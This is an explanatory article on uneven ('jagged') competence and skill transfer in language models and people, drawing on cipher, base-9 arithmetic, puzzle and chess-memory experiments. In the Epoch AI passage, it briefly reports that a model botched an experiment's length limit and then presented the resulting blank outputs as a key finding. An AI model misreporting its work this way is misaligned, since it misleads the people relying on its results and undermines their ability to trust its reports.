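# Uneven competence and skill transfer in language models and people

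## What uneven competence and skill transfer mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. The strongest models of 2026 write professional software and have helped to settle mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Yet on ordinary freelance commissions, such as a floor plan or a short advertisement, the same models still produce work that a paying client would reject more often than not. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and some have tried to measure it. Every person is uneven too, so a model's abilities are usually called jagged only when its results differ widely on tasks that people find about equally hard.

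A skill transfers when practice at one task improves performance at another. Psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century, partly because schools want to know whether learning Latin or chess helps children with anything else. AI developers have much the same question about what to train their models on. A popular explanation of jaggedness is that models do well at whatever they have practised, and that this practice does not improve their performance at other tasks. These two claims need different evidence.

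### How a model gets its abilities

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which they run an enormous collection of text through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the piece that actually follows would have received a higher probability. The model picks up whatever regularities help it predict the text, so it can learn grammar and geography without anyone programming them in.

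Two kinds of later training make this predictor useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The scorer matters a good deal for jaggedness. A program can check whether code runs or a sum is right, so developers can grade millions of attempts quickly. Grading a logo or a condolence letter is slower and less reliable. Pretraining text covers some subjects better than others, but this difference in grading would tend to make a model's abilities uneven even if the text covered every subject equally.

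All of this material makes up the model's training distribution, which is the kinds of text and tasks in its training data and how often each occurs. The web has many instructions for boiling an egg in an ordinary kitchen, so data density is high for that task, meaning that a lot of training material is close to it. Instructions for boiling an egg high in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature, are scarcer. A request to boil an egg where water boils at 60 °C is out-of-distribution, or far from anything common in the training data. The usual answer, a number of minutes, is also wrong there, because the white would hardly set no matter how long the egg stayed in the water.

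A model might still get the last case right, since the facts it needs (how egg protein sets, what boiling point means) are common enough separately. So there is no single way to measure distance from the training data. The 60-degree question is close to familiar text in its wording but far from it in its answer. Distance is also hard to measure in practice because leading developers do not publish their training data, so outside researchers have to estimate its density from proxies, such as how much public text exists on a subject.

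### Distance and transfer as separate claims

The distance claim is that a model's accuracy falls as tasks get further from its training data. To test it, researchers give the same model tasks that use one rule in a common setting and in a rare one, then compare the scores. This works only if the rare version is not harder for some other reason, such as requiring more steps. If that condition is met, lower accuracy on the rare version supports the claim, and similar accuracy on both weakens it.

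The transfer claim is that training on task A does little for task B. To test it, researchers train one copy of a model on A, ideally train a second copy for the same amount on something unrelated, and test both on B. Any gap between the copies on B is transfer, but it still needs interpreting. Training on A may have taught the model something new that B also requires, or it may have led the model to use an ability it already had, for example by writing out its working at greater length. Researchers call the second case elicitation.

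A model could be broadly competent without any transfer between skills, and skills could transfer in a model whose competence is uneven. If a developer trained a model on ten thousand kinds of task, and nothing learned on one ever helped with another, the model would still look broadly competent because users would seldom ask for anything else. Conversely, training on mathematics could improve a model's legal reasoning, and its answers could still get worse as the legal disputes became more obscure. Broad competence is therefore weak evidence for transfer, and surprising failures are weak evidence against it.

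### Near transfer, far transfer and common elements

Psychologists classify transfer by how similar the two tasks are. In near transfer, practice on one task improves a very similar one. For example, a person who can drive a car soon learns to drive a van. In far transfer, practice improves a task only loosely related to the first. An example would be if learning to drive made someone better at planning a household budget because both require foresight. Psychologists have little doubt that near transfer occurs, but they disagree about far transfer.

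Everyday vocabulary may make far transfer sound more likely than it is. People use the word "reasoning" both for solving a sudoku and for judging whether an apology will offend. The sudoku solver eliminates candidate digits one by one, while the person judging the apology thinks about a particular reader and an old quarrel. These tasks are structurally different, meaning that their solutions share few steps or representations (the forms in which a mind or a model holds the relevant information).

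Nineteenth-century schools relied on the doctrine of formal discipline, which held that the mind consists of general faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and that exercising a faculty strengthens it for every later use. Schools justified the time spent on Latin and mathematics as this kind of exercise.

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested the doctrine by measuring one ability, training another, and then measuring the first again, a design researchers still use. In one set of experiments, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s* until they were much faster. Before and after this practice, they took tests at marking other things, such as misspelled words. In another set, six people estimated the areas of paper shapes. In training, they guessed the areas of rectangles and learned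 the true area after each guess. They got better at rectangles, but with one exception they improved less on other shapes of similar size.

The skill was uneven even within the training series. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres but only 3.1 for areas of 42. With ten guesses at each size, a single jump like that could be luck, but in four of the six series they analysed, the two psychologists could show that luck did not explain all of the jumps. They concluded that practice at one task carries over to another only where the two have "identical elements". Later writers turned this into the common-elements theory, which holds that transfer depends on what two tasks share and falls off quickly as they share less.

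The theory's weak point was already visible in 1901. The exception in the area experiment was a participant who improved about as much on the other shapes as on the familiar ones. Thorndike and Woodworth explained that this person had noticed a constant bias in their guesses, learned to correct for it, and applied the correction to every shape, so the habit of correcting was an element that both tasks shared. They may well be right, but they named the element after seeing the result, and if any habit found afterwards can count as a shared element, no result could contradict the theory. It makes a prediction only when someone lists the shared steps before the training starts and says which tests should improve and which should not. Likewise, if training on mathematics raises a language model's score in law, saying afterwards that both involve reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

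### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The word "jagged" entered discussion of AI through an experiment on office work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues studied 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some could use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and some could use GPT-4 and also received an overview of how to write instructions for it.

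About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market through 18 small tasks, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a ten-point scale, human graders gave the group without AI an average of 4.4 and the two groups with AI averages of 5.7 and 5.9.

The other half of the consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of them got it right, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the overview. Yet the recommendations written with AI scored higher for coherence, so the errors were not obvious.

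Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier", where two tasks can look equally hard to a professional even though AI can help with only one of them. Their experiment shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are, because the researchers designed the brand task to be hard for GPT-4 and pretested it to make sure. The experiment also measured consultants working with GPT-4 rather than the model alone, and some of the loss in performance came from consultants who trusted its output too readily.

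The term "jagged intelligence", which describes the models themselves, appeared the following year. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to a post of 25 July 2024 by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy wanted a name for the "strange, unintuitive" fact that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems and still fail at very simple ones. His example was a model that answered incorrectly when asked which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. Three minutes after the post, Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consulting study, replied with a link to the paper, and Karpathy conceded that the word "jagged" might have come from there.

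Some reports of jaggedness compare different models without saying so. Karpathy made this point in 2026, in remarks covered by The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. Many people form their opinion of AI from a free chatbot or a voice mode that runs on an outdated model, while others use the newest models inside capable coding tools. If the free chatbot fails at an easy task and the newest model succeeds at a hard one, that does not show uneven competence, because a single model would have to do both.

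### The pattern in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But it scores about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work. The best score on that index in November 2026 was 41.3%, by Claude Fable 5.2. Both index scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

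*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real commissions in 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Some of that rise came from a better setup. The July testers gave each model a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

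In the July results, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a project would take a person increased. If models found the same things hard as people do, success rates should have fallen. Models still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. The finding on working time is rough because the numbers behind it are small (15.8% of 240 is 38 projects). The results also don't show why a project failed. The model may have seen too little of that kind of work in training, handled the drawing software clumsily, or misjudged what the client wanted.

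Models have repeatedly shown poor judgment in tests at Epoch AI, a research group that gives them its own staff's work and grades them as it would an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a style from examples. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models being tested. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including Fable 5.2, took another round of these tests in November, and none met the group's standard for employees.

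The leading models are also uneven in slightly different ways. GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch AI's combined ranking for mathematics but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 points to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The gap is small, but it suggests that some of the pattern depends on each developer's choices, and not only on the text available to all of them.

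In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) argues that the gaps in models' abilities are no longer defined by invented facts or simple errors, such as misjudging whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate, as a website, a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The result covered 35 major works, and checks by Mollick and other AI systems found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. When Mollick asked for notes on why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about the poems. Each problem took minutes to fix, but the model had noticed none of them. Mollick was not sure whether to blame the model, the instructions or a difference in taste.

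This is one user's experience with one model, but it fits the Epoch results. It also makes the distance claim harder to test. Wrong sums are easy to count, but it is much less clear how to measure the distance between the training data and a request for a site that "teaches you about poetry", or how to score the answer. The gaps also keep changing because developers work to close them. *The Shape of AI*, an essay in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, gives the example of mathematics, where models improved rapidly once their weakness had become an obvious obstacle. If the distance claim is right, training on a gap should close it. But that improvement is not evidence for or against transfer unless someone also checks how the new training affected the model's other abilities.

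## Ciphers and base-9 addition in common and rare forms

Ciphers and addition problems test the distance claim more cleanly than a website about poetry does, because each has one correct answer and its rule may be very common on the web in one form but very rare in another.

### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher hides a message by moving every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, *a* becomes *b*, and *z* wraps round to *a*. The reader decodes the message by moving every letter back. There are 25 possible shifts, and a person who can undo one can undo the others by counting a different number of places.

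People use some of the 25 shifts far more than others. Members of online forums post puzzle hints in a shift of 13, known as rot-13, so that nobody reads them by accident ("Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!"). A shift of 3 is familiar because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1 because it is the natural example for explaining the idea. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) counted the shifts in C4, a large public collection of web text, and found that these three were the most common. Rot-13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

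The team then gave GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, coded versions of 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. Each prompt named the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at a shift of 1 and 76% at a shift of 3, but only 2% at a shift of 2. It decoded about half in rot-13 and fewer than 3% at each of the 22 uncommon shifts. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% in rot-13 and 0% at every other shift.

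If GPT-4 had been counting along the alphabet, a shift of 2 should have been about as easy as a shift of 1 or 3. Spelling was not the obstacle either. Language models read text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, but GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of the 1,000 words McCoy and colleagues gave it. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3, which fits less neatly with an explanation based on frequency. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained more explanations of ciphers, and fewer forum posts, than C4 does. That may be right, but it also shows that public text is only a rough guide to what a particular model has seen.

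The same gap appeared in other pairs of tasks. GPT-4 correctly joined the first letters of a list of words into an acronym 76% of the time, but the second letters only 3% of the time. It converted Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) correctly in 33% of cases, but in none when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead. It put sentences into Pig Latin correctly 39% of the time, compared with 13% for "Boar Etruscan", which the researchers invented by changing the ending *-ay* to *-uv*.

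### How a likely sentence displaces the correct one

Accuracy also depended on what the encoded sentence said. McCoy and colleagues used rot-13 to encode ordinary news sentences, versions with some improbable words swapped in ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and shuffled versions that were no longer grammatical. The rule was the same for all of them, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

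In another test, the team changed one word in each ordinary sentence to an unlikely word with a similar spelling. GPT-4 gave the more likely word more often than the correct one. It wrote "changed" instead of "chanted" and "others" instead of "otters". In a question about whether some people were building a bridge "of their owl", it wrote "own". The rot-13 forms of "owl" and "own", *bjy* and *bja*, differ by one letter.

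Bayes' rule, a standard result about probabilities, describes how this can happen. The input is the coded text and the output is a candidate for the hidden sentence:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left-hand side is the probability that a candidate is the hidden sentence, given the coded text, and ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, P(input | output) is the probability of this coded text if the candidate were the hidden sentence. It depends only on the cipher's rule. P(output) is how probable the candidate was before anyone saw the coded text.

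For someone who applies the rule perfectly, P(input | output) is 1 for the true sentence and 0 for every other, so multiplying by P(output) doesn't change the answer, however odd the true sentence is. A model that has learned the rule imperfectly gives the wrong candidates a little probability, which P(output) can magnify.

Suppose the familiar sentence ending in "own" is 100 times likelier beforehand than the true one ending in "owl", and the model applies the rule well enough to favour the true sentence by 99 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 99 to 100 for the true sentence, so the model is right about half the time. If it applies the rule well enough to favour the true sentence by 9,999 to 1, the combined odds become 9,999 to 100 and it is right about 99% of the time. If the two sentences had been equally likely beforehand, the original 99 to 1 would have been enough for 99% accuracy.

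These figures assume that the model picks answers in proportion to their probabilities. McCoy and colleagues set GPT-4 to always choose the most likely continuation, which would make the change abrupt. In the example, the model would be wrong while its grasp of the rule was below 100 to 1 and right once it was above. Across many sentences with different odds, though, average accuracy would still fall gradually as the true sentences became less likely. The researchers argue that anything trained to predict text faces a problem of this form and should make the errors that result, but they don't claim that a model does this calculation.

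The account also links the two findings. A model trained on few examples of a shift learns its rule poorly, so P(output) has more influence and the answer drifts towards common text. GPT-4's answers at a shift of 10 roughly fit this pattern. One was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, and another was a version of the sentence about the quick brown fox. Its answers at that shift were on average 68 single-character edits away from the correct ones, compared with about 3 for rot-13.

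Some mistakes need a different explanation. In one sentence coded with a shift of 2, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" instead of the correct and more common word "decision". The instructions were about ciphers and decoding, and their vocabulary seems to have influenced the answer.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same kinds of effect. Like the original, it claims only that one task is harder than another for a model, and cautions that a better prompt might raise the scores on both.

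### Reasoning models on the same ciphers

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought (step-by-step working) before answering. In the Bayesian picture, this should help by improving the model's grasp of the rule. A model that decodes letter by letter makes a series of small predictions, each with 26 possible answers, so the probability of the whole sentence should matter less at each step.

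*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of how writing out the steps can help. GPT-4o correctly decoded a message with a shift of 6 after writing out how each letter mapped to another, but when asked to encode a message, it answered immediately and got it wrong.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 some of their original tests. On rot-13, it decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It did much better than GPT-4 but was still sensitive to the probability of the answer. On the original pairs of common and rare tasks, the gap had nearly vanished. For instance, o1 scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones.

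Differences can be hard to see when scores are that close to 100%, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They asked o1 to sort lists in which every word began with *i*, and it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also compared a shift of 13 with the rarer shift of 12. o1 did about equally well on both when the hidden sentences were highly probable, but better with 13 when they were not. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 wrote much longer working for the rare shift and for second-letter acronyms. OpenAI hid the working, but users could see its length.

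Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that writing out the steps didn't fully remove the effect of text probability on models. They tested models at all 25 cipher shifts, on words sorted into five groups by probability, with prompts that led the model through the decoding one letter at a time.

Two years later, *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) repeated this test at all 25 shifts with words from the most probable group. When simply asked to work step by step, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, decoded 98.4% of the words at its highest effort setting. GPT-4o decoded 79.5%, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 44.2%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 0.8%.

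The test used 25 words for each shift, so a score of 98.4% means 10 errors in 625 words. Even if all 10 fell on the 22 uncommon shifts, o3-mini would still have gotten 98% of those words right. But the test was easier than the 2023 one because it used single common words instead of whole sentences, and it didn't include improbable answers, which had given o1 the most trouble. Scores like these are also sensitive to the prompt. When the researchers asked o3-mini to choose a strategy before solving the problem, its score fell to 24.6%, mainly because it put its answers in the wrong format.

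### Addition in base 9

Everyday numbers are in base 10, which has ten digits, and each column is worth ten times the one to its right. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. Addition otherwise works the same way.

Adding 75 + 48 in base 9 starts in the right-hand column, where 5 + 8 makes thirteen. That is one nine and four left over, so the adder writes 4 and carries 1. In the next column, 7 + 4 plus the carried 1 makes twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the adder writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 134. A model that falls back on the familiar base-ten method will write 123.

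*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2 on 11 familiar tasks with altered conditions, including addition in base 9. The models also had to run programs in a made-up version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, find chords on a retuned guitar, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. In another task, they had to work out the positions of objects on a map whose compass directions had been rotated.

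A model might fail an altered task just because it ignored or misread the alteration, so each task came with a much simpler comprehension check. In arithmetic, the check asked for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9 the number after 8 is 10, and a model that answers 9 is still working in base ten. GPT-4's results on two-digit addition, in per cent, were:

| Base | Answering directly | Working step by step | Comprehension check |
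|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 |

When asked to count in base 9, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time, but it still got most of the sums wrong. Misread instructions could explain some of these errors, but far from all of them. This is even clearer in the compass task, which reversed every direction so that north pointed down and east pointed left. GPT-4 passed the comprehension check every time but placed all three objects correctly in 9% of cases, compared with 98% on an ordinary map.

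The size of the drop varied widely by task. When working step by step, GPT-4 fell from 73.5% to 24.8% in predicting what programs would do, but only from 98.8% to 82.7% on a logic test when the premises were rewritten to contradict common sense. Wu and colleagues note that the logic task may allow a shortcut. If the rewriting replaced dogs with headphones, a model can change headphones back to dogs and solve the familiar version.

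Models that were better at the common form of a task were usually better at the rare form too. One task used the card game SET, in which players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of four features. The altered version changed the rule for one feature. GPT-4 completed 100% of the ordinary sets and 61% of the altered ones. Claude scored 64% and 35%, PaLM-2 62% and 13%, and GPT-3.5 37% and 7%, so the models ranked in the same order on both versions. The correlation didn't hold on the compass task, where GPT-4 was the best model on an ordinary map but had the largest drop.

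Memorising answers to the common form would not by itself help a model do better on the rare one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in the same model, and the results with longer sums suggest a mixture of the two. When the numbers went from two digits to four, GPT-4's step-by-step accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. It had a method that worked some of the time in base 9, and something more reliable in base 10.

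### Whether the rare forms are simply harder

One objection, which Wu and colleagues also raise, is that people find base 9 harder than base ten too, and some of these rare forms may be harder for anyone. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average than sums in base ten. In the music task, they asked for a particular note of a well-known tune in an unfamiliar key. Musicians often do this by recalling the note in the usual key and then converting it. If a model does the same, it has to complete the common task and then take another step.

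Several comparisons suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Sums are longer in base 8 than in base 9, and base 16 needs six extra digits, but both are more common in text than bases 9 and 11 because programmers use them. When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored higher in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. The pattern was weaker when it worked step by step, with base 8 only about four points ahead of base 11. The ciphers give a similar comparison, since a shift of 2 cannot be much harder than shifts of both 1 and 3.

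McCoy and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on sorting. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in web text as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse. For numbers, mentions of descending order are slightly more common than mentions of ascending order. GPT-4 scored 80% on descending lists and 82% on ascending ones, so reversing an order was not hard in itself.

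Examples in the prompt also closed much of the gap in arithmetic. With 16 worked sums in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on equally hard sums rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base 8. Accuracy in base 9 was still lower than in base 10, and the improvement was levelling off by the sixteenth example.

Difficulty also matters. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that the leading models of 2025 became unreliable at ordinary base-ten addition as the numbers grew longer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made most of their errors by misaligning the columns or by slipping on a borderline carry, for example by carrying a 1 when the digits added up to only 9. The carrying errors looked independent of one another. If a model has a probability *p* of slipping at each borderline carry, it gets through *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, it gets a sum with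 50 such carries right only about 60% of the time. Long sums are also rarer than short ones, so this result doesn't completely separate the effect of difficulty from that of rarity.

### Models whose training data is fully known

Every experiment so far has relied on guesses about what was in the training data for GPT-4 or o1. Researchers can avoid guessing by training a small model from scratch on data they made themselves.

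Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models on short strings of letters and two operations. One was rot-13. The other moved each letter one position to the left and sent the first letter to the end, so APPLE became PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the models learned to write the intermediate string before the final answer. The models had from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

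On new strings with combinations of operations from training, a model got both the working and the answer right 100% of the time. It scored 0% when a test involved an operation that had never appeared in training. The 0% is unsurprising, because the model had not been told what the new operation was and no learner could have worked it out.

In a third, more informative condition, the training data contained both operations and every pairing of them except moving the letters twice. Given that pairing, the model produced a correct intermediate string every time but a correct final answer in 0.01% of cases, so it couldn't combine the operations it had learned in a new way.

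A model's written working can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to apply the two operations in one order and tested it on the other. One operation changes letters and the other changes positions, so APPLE becomes CCYRN in either order. The model's final answers were all correct but its working was all wrong, presumably because it wrote the steps in the order it had learned.

The models also failed on strings of three or five letters after training on strings of four, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. But when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture in which only about 0.015% of the examples used an unfamiliar combination, it soon learned to handle that combination.

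The paper also offers a theorem in support of the distance claim. It measures the gap between the training and test distributions by a quantity Δ, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. According to the theorem, a model's average test error is at most the sum of its average training error, 2*B*Δ, and a term that shrinks as training data grows, where *B* is the largest possible error on any one problem. Once Δ passes one half, 2*B*Δ is larger than *B*, so the limit adds nothing, since the average error can never exceed *B*. Δ is 1 for an operation missing from the training data, so the theorem allows the failures that Zhao and colleagues observed but doesn't predict them. The evidence for the distance claim therefore comes from the experiments.

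In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model on the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia scrambled a million boards at random, had a conventional program solve each one, and wrote each starting board and its solution as a string of symbols. The model learned to predict the next symbol, so after reading a starting board, it predicted the next move.

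The model then solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards. It couldn't have memorised them, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion solvable arrangements and the training data covered about one in ten million. Then Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from solved. It made several moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. In both cases it had given its first mistake a probability above 97%.

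The training data explains the failure. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so the million boards in the training data probably included none. The model was trained on the final move a million times, since every solution ends with one, but only after a long sequence of earlier moves. It lacked examples that began with a nearly solved board.

This is the best answer to the objection about difficulty, because here the rare form is easier, requiring one move instead of the dozens the common form requires. A person who could solve the scrambled boards would find the nearly solved one trivial.

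### From small models to current ones

A tiny model may be a poor guide to a large one. Bhatia's model was trained only on solutions to one puzzle, and the models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch were given only strings of letters. A large language model's training data includes explanations of how ciphers and number bases work in general. Large models are also less rigid. GPT-4 could decode rot-13 sentences of many different lengths, while a small model trained on four-letter strings failed on five-letter ones.

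To address this objection, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on their letter puzzles and saw similar trends. But those results still concern what the models learned from a narrow set of artificial puzzles, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles leave out much of the richness of language. The small models do show that a system can be almost perfect on common cases and fail on rare ones that are no harder. GPT-4's results at a shift of 2 suggest that large models could behave this way too, at least when they answered directly.

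Reasoning models can get around the problem by turning a rare form into a common one, which none of these small models could do. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), which reused the addition prompt from Wu and colleagues, prints a model's working for 66 + 50 in base 7. The model added the columns directly and got 146. It also converted the numbers to 48 and 35 in base ten, added them to get 83, and converted that back to 146. Only the conversion is unusual in the second method, and textbooks explain how to do it. A model that can run programs can get the same benefit by writing a few lines of code in a familiar language.

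Current reasoning models probably show little or no gap on the simple versions of these tasks, so failure at base-9 addition is no longer a fair example of what leading models get wrong. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in another test of number bases, whatever the base. The cipher results for o3-mini also suggest little or no gap, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than any of these. The effect of frequency may persist on problems hard enough to produce errors, or in the amount of working a model needs, as it did in o1.

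The reason the gap closed is less clear. A program can generate any number of coded messages and check every answer, so ciphers are well suited to reinforcement learning. If OpenAI trained its reasoning models on all 25 shifts, a shift of 2 was no longer rare for them, and their success is what the distance claim predicts. If it didn't, the models were applying a general method to a rare case, and distance from the training data matters less than it did for GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published the training data that would settle this.

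An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, shows how little practice may be needed. The model usually got base-7 addition wrong. In *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to train it on a single seven-digit sum, with a prompt that spelled out the column-by-column procedure. Its accuracy also rose on base-7 sums it had never seen, and peaked just as it was mastering the training sum. One sum can't have taught the model much new about base 7. The training more likely made it carry out a familiar procedure reliably, which would be elicitation. The improvement is also near transfer, since the new sums differed from the training sum only in their digits.

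## Chess on familiar and scrambled boards

The cipher and arithmetic tests changed part of the rule, such as the size of the shift or the number base. In chess, researchers can keep every rule fixed and change only how familiar the position is. A bishop still moves diagonally when the pieces are placed at random. Psychologists tested chess players on both real and scrambled boards decades before anyone tested language models this way.

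### What a master remembers after five seconds

In work that began in the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot looked for differences in how strong and weak chess players think. He found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but remembered positions much better. After looking for five seconds at a position from an unfamiliar game, masters typically put 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on the right squares.

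Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. Chase and Simon then tested the players on boards with randomly shuffled pieces. All three did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions, and the master did no better than the other two. So the master's advantage could not come from a better general memory.

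Chase and Simon explained masters' better recall of familiar positions with chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces that a player stores as single units. Short-term memory holds a handful of items. If a master has room for about five and remembers 20 pieces, each item must stand for about four pieces. A beginner has to remember a king, a rook and three pawns as separate items, while a master remembers them as one familiar defensive arrangement. Shuffling the pieces breaks up these arrangements, so the master has to remember pieces one at a time.

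The psychologists also had the players copy a position that stayed in view, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Players rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance. Chase and Simon therefore treated a longer pause as the boundary between chunks when players worked from memory. Pieces placed in quick succession tended to defend one another, stand on neighbouring squares or be of the same type. Pieces on either side of a long pause were related about as often as chance would predict. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were chains of pawns, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour.

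The results contradicted the prediction that players would differ only in the size of their chunks and all recall about the same number of them. The master averaged 7.7 chunks per middle-game position and the beginner 5.3. The master may have grouped chunks into larger units, or filled some gaps by working out where pieces usually stand. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later test of the theory, confirmed the two-second boundary but found that masters used much larger chunks than the master of 1973 had. It added to the theory templates, which are large stored patterns with some parts left open. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, tested 25 rated players and 25 people who didn't play, and identified chunks by what people recalled together on repeated attempts instead of by pauses. The two groups' chunks differed in almost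 every respect on real positions, and stronger rated players had larger chunks than weaker ones.

In a further test, Chase and Simon showed the master nine puzzle positions taken from real master games. The master recognised four of them, and recalled 83% of the pieces in those and 79% in the other five. Having seen the exact position before made almost no difference. The master remembered both groups well because their parts had come up many times in other games, so a position can be new as a whole and still be close to a player's experience.

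### The small advantage that survives

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with random boards and found that the strongest group recalled them better than the weakest in 12. The exception was the 1973 experiment, which had only three players and could easily have missed a small advantage. Textbooks often report that the master's advantage disappears on random boards.

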